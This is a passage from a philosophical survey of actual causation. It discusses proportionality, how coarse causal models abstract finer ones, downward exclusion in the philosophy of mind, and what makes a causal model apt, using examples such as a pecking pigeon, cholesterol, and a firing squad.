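Cei Maslen questions whether the claim about scarlet gives more information. If causes are in some sense sufficient for their effects, the claim about red tells us that any red chip would have been enough to cause the peck, and the claim about scarlet doesn't tell us that. Maslen proposes that causal claims involve contrasts. The chip's being scarlet *rather than cyan* caused the peck, but its being scarlet *rather than crimson* didn't. "The chip's being scarlet caused the peck" is true but unclear about which contrast the speaker means. This seems the most useful diagnosis, because it explains what is wrong with the claim without denying the dependence in the fine model.

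McHugh, in *Are causes ever too strong?*, goes further and argues that making a cause more specific never turns a true causal claim into a false one. In an example from McHugh's *DLM in the Causal Domain* (2020), Reyna was born in Bolton but has a Danish passport because her mother was born in Copenhagen. The explanation is acceptable, even though Reyna would presumably also have the passport if her mother had been born elsewhere in Denmark. McHugh presents this as a problem for Halpern's minimality clause, AC3. But that clause only removes unneeded variables, so it doesn't apply to "scarlet", which is a single value of a single variable.

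In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock suggests that the dispute arises from expecting one phrase to state both what happened and the rule linking it to the effect. Suppose a 32-pound picture falls off a hook that can hold 20 pounds. We can say separately that the picture weighed 32 pounds and that anything over 20 pounds falls. Together, these statements give all the information in "the picture's weighing over 20 pounds caused it to fall", and the exact weight is a perfectly good cause.

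Hitchcock even prefers the exact weight, because we can also use it to work out the picture's postage and whether someone could lift it, whereas a variable for "over 20 pounds" is designed for one effect. The homeowner with the stuck door had a similar problem, because one division of pushes was right for the door and another for the alarm. If only proportional claims were true, no single description of the push could identify a cause of both. Woodward accepts that Hitchcock's format captures the dependence equally well, but thinks we still need to know how fine a description is worth giving.

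### Scarlet or cyan

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's 2010 condition favours red over scarlet only if the modeller allows certain alternative values. Suppose the chip's variable has two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing scarlet to cyan stops Sophie from pecking, and changing it back makes her peck again. The two colours correspond one-to-one with pecking and not pecking, so scarlet is as proportional as red.

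| Values of the chip's variable | Does each value settle whether Sophie pecks? | Does each value go with a different result? | Do the values cover all four shades? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, not red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet, crimson, cyan, taupe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scarlet, not scarlet | No | No | Yes |
| Scarlet, cyan | Yes | Yes | No |

The trick works for any effect that depends on something we could change. We let one value describe what actually happened, in as much detail as we like, and the other describe an equally detailed state that would have prevented the effect. If a car going 50 miles an hour crashes on a bend because it is going faster than 30, we can use a variable whose only values are 50 and 20 miles an hour. The exact speed then passes the test as well as "over 30" does.

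An obvious repair is to require the values to cover every way the effect might have come about or failed to. This excludes "scarlet or cyan", but Franklin-Hall shows that it goes too far. Like any real pigeon, Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain with electricity. The best cause would then be "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or electrical stimulation". Similarly, an ecologist who explains a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers would have to cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake".

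Franklin-Hall also considers adding stability, in Woodward's sense of holding across many background conditions. The long disjunction looks less stable than red alone, because it works only if the conditions for all its parts hold. A red chip needs light, for instance, and food may need moving air to carry its smell. But we can include these conditions in the cause itself, as in "a red target in good light, or food in moving air", and so on. The new variable doesn't depend on any background conditions, so it is as stable as possible. She concludes that we need to limit which features of the world a variable can represent.

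Several philosophers have proposed such a limit. One proposal weighs proportionality against naturalness, so that red is preferred to an arbitrary list. But Rubenstein reports that Verónica Gómez Sánchez doubts that naturalness is the right standard. Suppose a pigeon pecks at both red and yellow, and physicists find that all red and yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye can't distinguish from others. "Red or yellow" would then be a fairly natural property, but it would still seem a needlessly disjunctive cause of a peck at a red chip.

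Woodward instead appeals to how scientists choose variables. They use separate variables for things that they can change independently and that work through different pathways. This rules out combining food with colour, because an experimenter can change either without changing the other. It is a sensible answer to the long disjunction, but it doesn't exclude "scarlet or cyan", which concerns only colour.

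### The paint factory

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends proportionality as a condition for causation by requiring variables to be exhaustive and exclusive. An exhaustive variable always takes at least one of its values, and an exclusive variable never takes more than one. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan isn't exhaustive, because the chip might have been beige. A variable with the values red and not red is exhaustive, so on this account it is the better variable.

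Franklin-Hall's repair required the values to cover every way of getting Sophie to peck. McDonald's requirement covers only the properties of one kind that one thing might have, such as the colours of the chip, so it doesn't lead to food and tickling. McDonald (2020), in *Strong Proportionality and Causal Claims*, holds that the two requirements also answer the objection about disjunctive causes, but they don't seem to be enough by themselves. The values "red or food or a tickle or electricity" and "none of these" are exclusive and exhaustive. McDonald's assumption that each variable represents one kind of property of one thing excludes a variable with these values, and this assumption is a limit of the sort that Franklin-Hall asked for.

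McDonald holds that both requirements depend on which possibilities are relevant. Suppose the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint. "Scarlet or cyan" is now exhaustive, and Sophie wouldn't have pecked if the chip hadn't been scarlet. In this setting, the chip's being scarlet did cause the peck.

McDonald treats the hemlock in the same way. People who hear the story normally assume that the only alternative to drinking hemlock was not drinking it. On that assumption the cause is proportional, though it might seem too specific because eating the leaves would also have killed Socrates. Weslake and Neil McDonnell object that people agree about such cases without being told the alternatives, so their judgements can't depend on the alternatives. McDonald replies that listeners all fill in the missing details alike, because they assume that a speaker has mentioned what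 is relevant.

The reply explains why the claim about hemlock sounds true, but it makes the verdict on Sophie unstable. If we learned that the factory could also have made crimson paint, the chip's being scarlet would no longer count as a cause on McDonald's account, even though the chip and everything that happened between it and Sophie's beak would be the same. This fits McDonald's broader view that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities.

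The but-for test is also sensitive to this choice, but less so. If the factory made only scarlet and crimson paint, and the variable had only those two values, the chip's colour would make no difference to the peck. Adding cyan would make it a but-for cause. But adding a value never removes existing alternatives, so a but-for cause remains one however many values we add. If we want causal claims to hold under finer descriptions, this is a good reason to treat proportionality as a standard for explanations.

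### Which grain do people prefer?

In 2021, Woodward knew of no experiment that had asked people about the two claims concerning Sophie. The closest work he could find was by Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, who studied how people tell real causes from misleading ones when they have no specific knowledge to rely on. Their results suggest that people prefer the description with the greatest causal contrast:

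P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)

With four equally common shades, the contrast for Sophie is 1 − 0 = 1 for red and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for scarlet. For the scarlet-only pigeon, it is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 for red and 1 − 0 = 1 for scarlet. For both pigeons, the proportional cause therefore has the larger contrast.

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, propose a different measure, based on how much information is lost when we merge a variable's values. They first calculate how much we learn about the effect E, on average, from an intervention on the cause C:

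I(C, E) = Σ q(c) P(e | do(c)) log₂ [P(e | do(c)) / P(e)], summed over the values c and e

Here q(c) is the probability of each intervention. The information lost is the formula's value for the fine variable minus its value for the coarse one. With four equally likely shades, both variables give 1 bit for Sophie, so replacing Shade with Colour loses nothing. For the scarlet-only pigeon, Shade gives 0.81 bits and Colour only 0.31, a loss of half a bit.

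Kinney and Lombrozo predicted that people like shorter causal claims but dislike losing information. In their first experiment, 450 people read about invented insects, mushrooms or rocks. In the insect story, larvae raised in warm tanks often developed blue wings, while only 1% of those in cold tanks did. The experimenters varied how much difference humidity made in the warm tanks. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include each of several statements in a summary. One statement was that a warm tank causes blue wings, and another was that a warm, humid tank does.

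A second experiment, with 483 people, used other percentages and asked for a rating of the shorter claim before showing the longer ones.

| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Blue wings in warm, dry tanks | Information lost (bits) | Claim with the higher average rating | Participants who rated "warm" above "warm, humid" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | Warm | 36% |
| 85% | 70% | 0.01 | No significant difference | 21% |
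| 98% | 70% | 0.06 | Warm, humid | 10% |
| 55% | 55% | 0 | Warm | 39% |
| 85% | 55% | 0.04 | Warm, humid | 10% |
| 98% | 55% | 0.11 | Warm, humid | 2% |

The results match the prediction, but the preference for the shorter claim is modest. Even when humidity made no difference, fewer than four in ten people rated "warm" above "warm, humid".

Causal contrast could also explain this pattern, so a third experiment, with 458 people, tested the two theories against each other. It divided temperature into four ranges and tested whether people would merge the middle two into "moderate". When both middle ranges gave blue wings 70% of the time, merging them lost no information, and people preferred the merged claim. They did so whether the extreme temperatures gave blue wings 1% or 43% of the time, although the merged claim's advantage in contrast was much smaller at 43%. When the two middle ranges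 gave blue wings 70% and 98% of the time, people preferred the more specific claim. These results fit the information-loss theory better than the contrast theory.

In three later experiments, Kinney and Lombrozo gave people a decision to make, such as which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock. If one type of an ingredient works for 70% of patients and another for over 80%, the difference matters to a pharmacy that wants medicines that work for at least 80% of patients, but not to one that only requires at least half. As predicted, people were more tolerant of losing information that was irrelevant to the decision.

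None of this shows people withdrawing a causal claim. Participants in the first experiment tended to rate all the accurate claims above the midpoint of the scale, even those they liked less. Kinney and Lombrozo interpret the ratings as preferences among claims that people already accept as true, though they say this needs further support. The question was also about what to put in a summary, and a statement can be true without belonging in one.

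These experiments concern general claims, but the question about Sophie concerns a single peck. The evidence on single events is mixed. Kinney and Lombrozo report that people favour explanations at the same level of generality as the thing they explain (Johnson and Keil 2014) and sometimes prefer more general causes to very specific ones (Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo 2021). But Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2017) found that people preferred concrete explanations even when the added detail did not help them predict the effect.

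Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing causal stories*, examined whether people learn to make predictions by modelling the causes that matter for their goals or by learning simpler associations. This bears on which details people keep in mind, but not on which causal claims they reject. To test whether people withdraw a causal claim, an experimenter could ask them whether the chip's being scarlet caused Sophie to peck, tell them that she also pecks at crimson, and then ask again.

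## Do causes at one level of description survive at a lower level?

Splitting red into scarlet and crimson gives one variable more values, whereas moving to a lower level usually replaces one variable with several, each of which can change while the others stay the same. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine a medical case where this matters. Researchers conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

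### Ten more units of cholesterol

Suppose that each unit of LDL adds one case of heart disease per 10,000 people and each unit of HDL prevents one:

Total = LDL + HDL
Cases = 100 + LDL − HDL

Total cholesterol can rise by ten units in many ways.

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in cases per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| 0 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
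| +5 | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| +20 | −10 | +10 | +30 |

Whether the extra ten units do harm depends on where they come from. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation *ambiguous* when setting a variable does not determine the values of the underlying causes.

In their invented figures, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is medium if exactly one of them is high. With a medium total, the chance of heart disease is 80% if LDL is high and 10% if HDL is high. The rate in the whole population is about 48%, so bringing everyone's total to medium could make heart disease much more common or much rarer.

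A randomised trial wouldn't expose the problem. If a drug brought people to a medium total by giving them high HDL and low LDL, the trial would show a rate of 10%, with no sign that another drug might have led to 80%. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report the whole range of possible effects, or simply to answer "can't tell".

They also consider figures on which the rate of heart disease is 30% whichever kind of cholesterol is high. A medium total then has a definite effect on heart disease. But in their example HDL causes a second disease, and the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on the mix. A coarse variable can therefore be adequate for one effect and not for another. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives a similar condition for drugs. A model can replace aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg with "took aspirin" if, for each person, every dose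 would have the same outcome.

This condition requires a coincidence in the detailed model, because two different mixtures must have exactly the same effect. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't happen. Spirtes and Scheines have to relax that assumption to allow for coarse variables that meet the condition.

When the mix of LDL and HDL matters, no equation linking heart disease to total cholesterol alone is correct. We then can't say whether a patient's total cholesterol caused a heart attack until we know what happened to their LDL and HDL.

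### When a coarse model matches a finer one

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give an exact definition of when a coarse model is an abstraction of a detailed one. Let τ turn each complete state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse model, much as we add LDL and HDL to get the total. A second function, τ_U, does the same for contexts, and a third, ω, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the coarse one. Write M(u, X ← x) for the state that model M reaches in context u after we set X to x. The coarse model M_H is an abstraction of the detailed model M_L if, for every context u and every allowed intervention,

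τ(M_L(u, X ← x)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(X ← x))

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, describe the two sides as two ways of moving from the detailed model to the coarse one that must give the same result. On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then translate the outcome into the coarse model. On the right, we translate the context and the intervention first and then compute the outcome in the coarse model.

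We can also start with a coarse intervention, such as setting total cholesterol to medium. We choose a detailed intervention that would bring it about, carry it out in the detailed model, and map the result back to the coarse level. The result must match the coarse model's prediction whichever detailed intervention we choose. Total cholesterol fails this test because one detailed intervention gives a rate of 80% and another gives 10%.

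Beckers and Halpern's example of success is a vote by 99 people on a proposal. The campaign in favour can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each advertisement, for each vote and for the number of votes in favour. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33, replaces the individual votes with a total for each group, and replaces the overall count with which side won.

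Making 20 particular members of the first group vote in favour and the other 13 vote against corresponds to setting the group's total to 20. Any other 20 members would do as well, because only the number of votes affects the result. If one member's vote counted ten times, the same total could lead to different winners, and the coarse model would fail as the one using total cholesterol does.

Making a single person vote in favour has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it leaves the group's total anywhere from 1 to 33, and no intervention on the coarse variables does that. Beckers and Halpern therefore exclude it from the allowed interventions. The coarse model can be accurate about every group and still not help someone find out what one voter could have changed.

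In Beckers and Halpern's definition of abstraction, the map τ between states determines the map ω between interventions. An earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues, let the modeller choose the two separately, which Beckers and Halpern show is too permissive. Suppose that in one model X2 copies X1, and the only interventions allowed are those that set X1. In a second model the two variables are unrelated, and the only interventions allowed are those that set both to the same value. If we translate each kind of intervention into the other, the models always give the same results. Each therefore counts as an abstraction of the other under the earlier definition, even though X1 causes X2 only in the first.

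If an abstraction is valid, the coarse model correctly predicts the coarse outcome of every allowed intervention. Few scientific models do this exactly. Beckers and colleagues discuss a model of El Niño that condenses wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific into two coarse variables. Its predictions are informative but approximate.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) measures how far a coarse model departs from the matching condition. When total cholesterol is medium, any single prediction is wrong by at least 35 percentage points for one of the two mixtures. A small average error is less reassuring for actual causation than for forecasting, because a coarse model that is right 99 times in 100 may be wrong about the event under investigation.

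A coarse model can match a finer one exactly and still be wrong about the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a model that makes correct predictions about real interventions but has an abstraction, in Beckers and Halpern's sense, that doesn't. It also describes a change that makes an incorrect model correct but breaks the rules for abstraction. Beckers and Halpern's definition compares models only with each other, so we still have to decide which real actions count as interventions on a coarse variable.

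### One squad, two shots

On an officer's order, two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either bullet would have been enough to kill him. In the coarse model, Squad is 1 if at least one soldier fires:

Squad = Order
Death = Squad

The detailed model has a variable for each shot:

A = Order
B = Order
Death = A ∨ B

Setting Squad to 0 corresponds to stopping both soldiers, and setting it to 1 corresponds to making at least one of them fire. The coarse and fine models give the same outcomes whether or not the officer gives the order, so the coarse model is a valid abstraction.

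The squad's firing is a but-for cause of the death. It consisted of two shots, either of which could have killed alone, just as either the match or the lightning could have burned the forest. Neither shot is a but-for cause, but each is a cause under the updated HP definition. Under the modified definition, the two shots form a joint cause, so the coarse cause survives at the lower level as a joint cause.

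This holds more generally for the modified definition, as long as each coarse variable summarises its own separate set of detailed variables and we can intervene on those sets. Suppose Y = y is a cause in the coarse model. Then changing Y to y′ while holding some other coarse variables at their actual values makes the effect go away. In the detailed model, we set the variables behind Y to values that correspond to y′ and hold the variables behind those other coarse variables at their actual values. Since the models match, the effect goes away here too. The detailed variables behind Y therefore satisfy AC2 together, so either all of them or a smaller subset must be a cause.

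The argument doesn't show which part. If A's bullet killed the prisoner just before B's arrived, adding a further variable would make A's shot a cause by itself, as it did for Suzy's throw. The coarse model and its result for the squad would stay the same. A court that wanted to know which soldier killed the prisoner would need the detailed model.

The rock-throwing example shows that the argument also fails for the updated definition. If we allow interventions only on the two throws and the bottle, the coarse model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. Under the updated definition, Billy's throw is a cause in the coarse model but not in the detailed one, where no other variable could take over its role. So two models can match on every allowed intervention and still differ on what caused what.

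Causes can also fail to survive a move from the lower level to the higher. Suppose that 60 of the 99 voters support the proposal, which needs 50 votes to pass, and that the three groups contribute 30, 20 and 10 of those votes. The proposal would get only 30 votes without the first group's and 40 without the second's, so the first two groups' totals are each a but-for cause of its passing. Without the third group's votes, it would still get 50 and pass. Under the modified definition, the third group's total is neither a cause nor part of one, because each of the other two totals is already a cause by itself.

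In the detailed model, however, any 11 supporters form a joint cause. If they all voted against, the proposal would get only 49 votes, and switching fewer votes would not defeat it. One such set is the ten supporters in the third group plus one from another group. Each of those ten is therefore part of a cause of the proposal's passing, although their group isn't. The coarse model lets us change the votes of a whole group, but not change the vote of one of the first group's 30 supporters while keeping the other 29 fixed.

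The stricter kind of abstraction proposed in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) seems unlikely to remove the difference in the rocks example. It matches each coarse mechanism with a particular arrangement of detailed mechanisms, in addition to matching the results of interventions. Combining the three detailed equations gives exactly the coarse equation for the bottle, so the mechanisms match, but the verdicts on Billy still differ.

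### Conditions under which causes carry over

Banihashemi, Khan and Soutchanski (2022), in *From Actions to Programs as Abstract Actual Causes*, use a different definition of causation and prove that, under certain conditions, causes match across levels. They work in the situation calculus, a logic that describes a history as a sequence of actions and gives rules for how each action changes the facts. The primary cause of a fact is the action that made it true, if the fact then stayed true until the end of the history. An earlier action is an indirect cause if it made the primary cause possible or allowed it to have that effect.

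In one example, a rescue robot updates its software, drives to an emergency and carries out a rescue. In the coarse description, the rescue is a single action. In the detailed description, it is a small program, "clear rubble or evacuate people", and the robot has helped if it does either. At the coarse level, the rescue is the primary cause of the robot having helped, driving to the scene is an indirect cause, and updating the software isn't a cause. The detailed description gives the same answers, with the program in place of the single action.

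For primary causes to carry over from the coarse level to the detailed one, Banihashemi and colleagues assume that:

- the coarse description is a *sound* abstraction, which means that every situation the detailed theory allows has a matching coarse one, where corresponding actions are possible and have corresponding results;
- every detailed action is part of carrying out some coarse action;
- a relevant fact that holds both before and after a coarse action also holds throughout it.

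The third assumption is needed to exclude histories like the following. Suppose someone switches on a lamp and an electrician then services it. At the coarse level, switching the lamp on is the primary cause of its being lit at the end, because it was lit before and after the service. But to service it, the electrician unplugged the lamp and plugged it in again. At the detailed level, the light went out and came back on, so the primary cause is the service.

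Indirect causes carry over too, but only if the initial state is completely known and the later action they helped to bring about is a cause at both levels. The corresponding theorems for the upward direction require a *complete* abstraction, in which every situation that the coarse theory allows has a matching detailed one.

These theorems apply to whole programs, not to the steps inside them. In the prisoner example, they could match "the squad fires" with "both soldiers shoot", but they wouldn't cover A's shot alone. They also apply only to effects that the coarse description can express. If we ask why the rubble is gone, the robot's program is a cause only in the weak sense that one way of carrying it out would clear the rubble. The robot could instead have carried it out by evacuating people, which would have left the rubble in place. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus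 Action Theories* (2023) extends the underlying framework to actions with uncertain outcomes by translating the environment's reactions as well as the agent's actions.

In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) want to find why a machine failed when a detailed model of it is too large to search. They prove a result for conditions adapted from the HP definition. They note that earlier work on abstraction either required an exact match between models, which may not exist, or did not relate the actual causes in one model to those in the other.

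Some conditions for causation require only that a suitable history exists, such as one in which the cause and the effect are both absent. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour look for these histories in a sample of the machine's possible histories. The remaining condition says that the effect follows the cause in *all* relevantly similar histories. They test it on an enlarged set, which merges similar states and may include histories that could never happen. Every history in the sample is possible, and whatever is true of every history in the enlarged set is true of every possible history. Any cause the method finds is therefore a cause in the detailed model, provided the merging doesn't hide differences along the causal path.

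However, the method may miss causes. It also omits the minimality clause, AC3, so a "cause" it finds could include events that contributed nothing.

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) later adapted the method to systems that involve chance. In one example, a car has to gain enough speed in a valley to reach a flag at the top of a hill. One coarse model merges three states of the car that lead to failure with different probabilities, so the merged state has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. To be safe, the paper counts a state as a cause of failure only if the lowest probability of failing by way of that state is greater than the highest probability of failing without it.

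The probability of failing by way of the merged state is 0.1, compared with 0.15 without it, so the merged state doesn't count as a cause. When it is split into three parts, one of them does. In that part, the car is at position 0.3 and accelerating towards the flag. The probability of failing by way of it is 0.345, compared with 0.15 without it.

Here refinement turns "no cause found" into "cause", and Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that it never removes a cause found in a coarser model. The guarantee depends on treating the coarse model's negative answer as "can't tell", which Spirtes and Scheines also recommended for cholesterol. In simulations of the car, a lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot, starting with a coarse model made the search up to 95% more efficient. A neural network controlled the car, but the method needs only a record of the system's states and how often each followed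 another.

### Does an intention exclude the neurons?

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether causes at one level of description exclude causes at another. Jaegwon Kim argued that lower-level causes exclude higher-level ones. According to his *exclusion principle*, if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, then no other property that supervenes on it can cause that effect. One property supervenes on another if the first can't differ without some difference in the second. So if a brain state is sufficient for a movement, an intention that supervenes on that state can't cause the movement.

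List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, argue that the intention can instead exclude the neurons as the cause. Their main example comes from experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different firing patterns have the same average, so many patterns can realise the same intention.

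Let I be the monkey's intention, N the exact pattern of firing that realised it on this occasion, and R the reaching movement. P □→ Q means that if P were the case, Q would be too. It is true if Q holds in all the possible situations closest to the actual one in which P holds. For List and Menzies, the intention is a cause of the movement if it makes a difference to it, which takes two counterfactuals:

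I □→ R
¬I □→ ¬R

Both seem true. The corresponding pair for the neurons is

N □→ R
¬N □→ ¬R

The first of these is true, but List and Menzies hold that the second is false. If that exact pattern hadn't occurred, a slightly different one would have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. The intention is therefore a cause of the movement, but the pattern that realised it isn't. They call this *downwards exclusion*.

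They also prove that if the intention makes a difference, it excludes the pattern exactly when the movement still occurs in some of the closest situations without the pattern that still contain the intention. If the movement occurs in none of these, both are causes. And if the monkey makes some highly specific movement only when the pattern occurs, the pattern is a cause and the intention isn't. So, depending on the system, either one can exclude the other, or neither does.

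Kim had already said that he meant causation as *production*, a stronger relation than counterfactual dependence. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production adequately. If it just means that the effect reliably follows the cause, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant. This is a good objection to that reading, but production can also be read as Dowe's exchange of conserved quantities, and the energy that moves the monkey's arm passes through particular cells.

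Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections from the other side. The first uses a case much like the paint factory that makes only scarlet and cyan. Sophie the pigeon pecks at a crimson disc, drawn at random from a box whose only other disc is blue, so if the disc hadn't been crimson, she wouldn't have pecked. On List and Menzies's account, the disc's being crimson is now a cause alongside its being red. Jäger finds this implausible because the exact shade still seems superfluous.

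List and Menzies defend the assumption that a slightly different realiser would have taken the actual one's place. They think ordinary speakers expect a causal claim to stay true when the circumstances change a little. They discuss Lewis's example, in which a letter of recommendation gets one candidate a job, so another candidate moves to a distant city, marries and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have lived and so would never have died. We still hesitate to say that the letter caused a descendant's death, because so many small changes would have broken the connection. But their defence concerns how people usually speak, and in Jäger's example the contents of the box make the assumption false.

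Jäger's second objection concerns the first counterfactual in each pair. On Lewis's rules, no other situation is as close to the actual one as it is to itself, so I □→ R is automatically true whenever I and R both happen. List and Menzies let other situations count as equally close, so that the counterfactual can be false even when I and R both happen. They argue that Lewis's rule treats true and false suppositions differently for no good reason. From "if I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet", it doesn't follow that the tea would taste sweet with sugar and castor oil. That inference should be just as bad when I have in fact stirred in the sugar. Jäger replies that their account depends on an unexplained choice of which situations count as equally close.

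Jäger's alternative brings back Yablo's condition that a cause must be required for its effect. The disc's being crimson fails that condition whatever else was in the box. Jäger sets aside "badly disjunctive" events when applying the condition, because otherwise "red or has a worm attached" would rule out red in the same way. Jäger keeps the exclusion principle, so an event and its realiser are never both causes of the same effect, but gives up the claim that every physical effect with a cause has a microphysical one.

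These views differ on the firing squad, whose action can be described as "the squad fired" or, more specifically, as "both soldiers fired". If the most likely way for the soldiers not to have both fired was that one rifle jammed, the other soldier would still have killed the prisoner, so on List and Menzies's account only the squad's firing was a cause. If the most likely way was that the officer gave no order, the prisoner would have lived, and both descriptions give a cause. The actual order, shots and wounds are the same in both cases.

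On Jäger's account, "both soldiers fired" isn't required in either case, since one shot would have been enough. The modified HP definition also treats both cases alike, but gives the opposite answer. The squad's firing is a cause in the coarse model and the pair of shots is a cause in the detailed one, because the definition depends only on whether some change to the two shots would have saved the prisoner, not on which change was most likely.

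## Which models are fit to settle a causal question?

In Ned Hall's recoding example, changing the variables turns a non-cause into a cause. Halpern pairs the original model with a story in which Alice reports which party Betty prefers, David reports Edward's preference, and a clerk writes both down. Let A be Alice's report, D David's report and B the clerk's record for Betty, where 1 means the Democrats. All three are 1, and B = A. Now replace A with X, which is 1 when the two reports agree and 0 otherwise. Then B is 1 if and only if X = D. This equation is true, but it makes David's report about Edward a but-for cause of the record for Betty.

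Hall thinks this result is silly even if causal claims are always relative to a model. Halpern replies that the recoded model suits a different story, in which David still reports Edward's preference but Alice's replacement learns only whether Betty and Edward agree. Both could be right, since a model can fit one situation and not another. Philosophers call a model *apt* if it is fit for deciding what caused what in a given situation. So why is the recoded model not apt for the original story of Alice and David?

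Part of the answer is that the model lacks an arrow from D to X. X depends on D because the two reports would have disagreed if David had reported something else. Since A is actually 1, the equation should be X = D. David's report is then no longer a but-for cause, because changing D also changes X and leaves B at 1. But all three versions of the HP definition still count it as a cause, because they let us hold X at 1 while setting D to 0, which makes B 0. In the clerk's office, X can stay at 1 when D is 0 only if Alice's report changes too. X is not separate from D, because David's report is part of what X describes.

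### Separate variables for separate things

McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* lists three requirements that almost everyone accepts: a variable's values must be exclusive, they must be exhaustive, and different variables must stand for distinct events. Whether the recoded model meets them all depends on what "distinct" means. If it means only that the events can happen together or apart, X and D are distinct, because the reports can agree or disagree whichever party David names. If distinct events also can't share parts, X and D aren't distinct, so only this stricter reading blocks Hall's result.

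Some authors also require values to describe intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of anything else. McDonald shows why with a variable that is 1 if she is "such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 B.C." If we allowed it, a fact about a living philosopher would count as a cause of Plato's grief. The requirement also excludes X, since agreeing with David isn't an intrinsic property of Alice's report. But it excludes too much, because being a widow isn't intrinsic either. Socrates's wife, Xanthippe, might have cared little for him but valued being married, in which case becoming a widow is what made her sad. McDonald suggests excluding only *purely* extrinsic properties, but this makes the agreement between two reports a borderline case.

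A stricter proposal, which McDonald attributes to Toby Handfield and colleagues, is that every arrow must correspond to a physical process. This rules out the recoded model, because no such process runs from David's report to the record for Betty. It would probably rule out models of omissions too. And someone who can already trace every process knows much of what the model was supposed to help them find out.

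Halpern and Hitchcock offer more practical advice. They judge a choice of variables by whether the resulting equations are inaccurate, misleading or incomplete about the effects of interventions. In one of their examples, a careless camper will go camping in early June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave his campfire unattended and start a fire in June. Let C be 1 if he goes camping. If a single variable F records whether there is a fire at any time, the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. If F instead has three values, for no fire, a fire in May and a fire in June, there is a solution, but the equations imply that starting a fire in June would send him camping. Using one variable for each month solves both problems:

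C = 1 − F₁
F₂ = C × (1 − F₁)

We can apply this test without knowing what caused what. For example, we can find out whether a fire in June would affect the camper's plans without deciding what caused any actual fire. But the coarse model of Suzy and Billy also passes the test, because it correctly predicts what happens to the bottle whichever children throw. A model can therefore be accurate about every intervention it represents and still lack the variable that distinguishes a cause from a backup.

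### Which possibilities count?

Whether two events are distinct can depend on what else could have happened. In the railway example, Flipper sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. If there could only have been one train, the two tracks can't both be occupied. McDonald notes that the tracks then shouldn't have separate variables, and the flip isn't a cause of the train's arrival. If there could have been a second train, each track can have its own variable, and the flip becomes a cause. McDonald calls the range of ways a situation could have gone its "modal profile", and leaves open whether there is always a correct one.

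Halpern and Hitchcock suggest using variables for whether each track is *blocked*, since both tracks could be blocked at once. This avoids the distinctness problem but doesn't settle whether the flip is a cause. Under the updated HP definition, the flip is a cause, because the train would have needed it if the left-hand track had been blocked. Under the modified definition, the flip and the clear left-hand track form a joint cause. Halpern and Hitchcock use normality to avoid this conclusion.

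Another way to avoid it is to allow only *serious* possibilities into the model. This also keeps some omissions from counting as causes. If the Queen had watered your plants, they would have lived, but her watering them wasn't a serious possibility, so no apt model includes it. But it is hard to say what makes a possibility serious. If our interests decide, then what caused what depends partly on us. If "serious" means "relevant to what caused the effect", we have to know what caused the effect before we can build the model.

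The choice of values can also limit which cases a model can represent. Suppose Jones dies just before his 80th birthday, and a variable records whether he dies then or lives on. Both values presuppose that he was born, so the variable has no suitable value for a case in which he wasn't. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that his birth can't be a cause of his death in a model with this variable. The requirement that a variable have a suitable value for every case the model allows is easy to state without causal knowledge, but it only determines which variables can go together. We still have to decide which question about his death to ask.

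### Can careful modelling replace normality?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that a theory of causation doesn't need a distinction between default and deviant values. When a theory seems to need one, they attribute the problem to the model. According to McDonald, they require a model to include "enough events to capture the essential structure of the situation being modelled". The coarse model of the bodyguard's unneeded antidote fails this requirement because it leaves out whether the antidote neutralised any poison.

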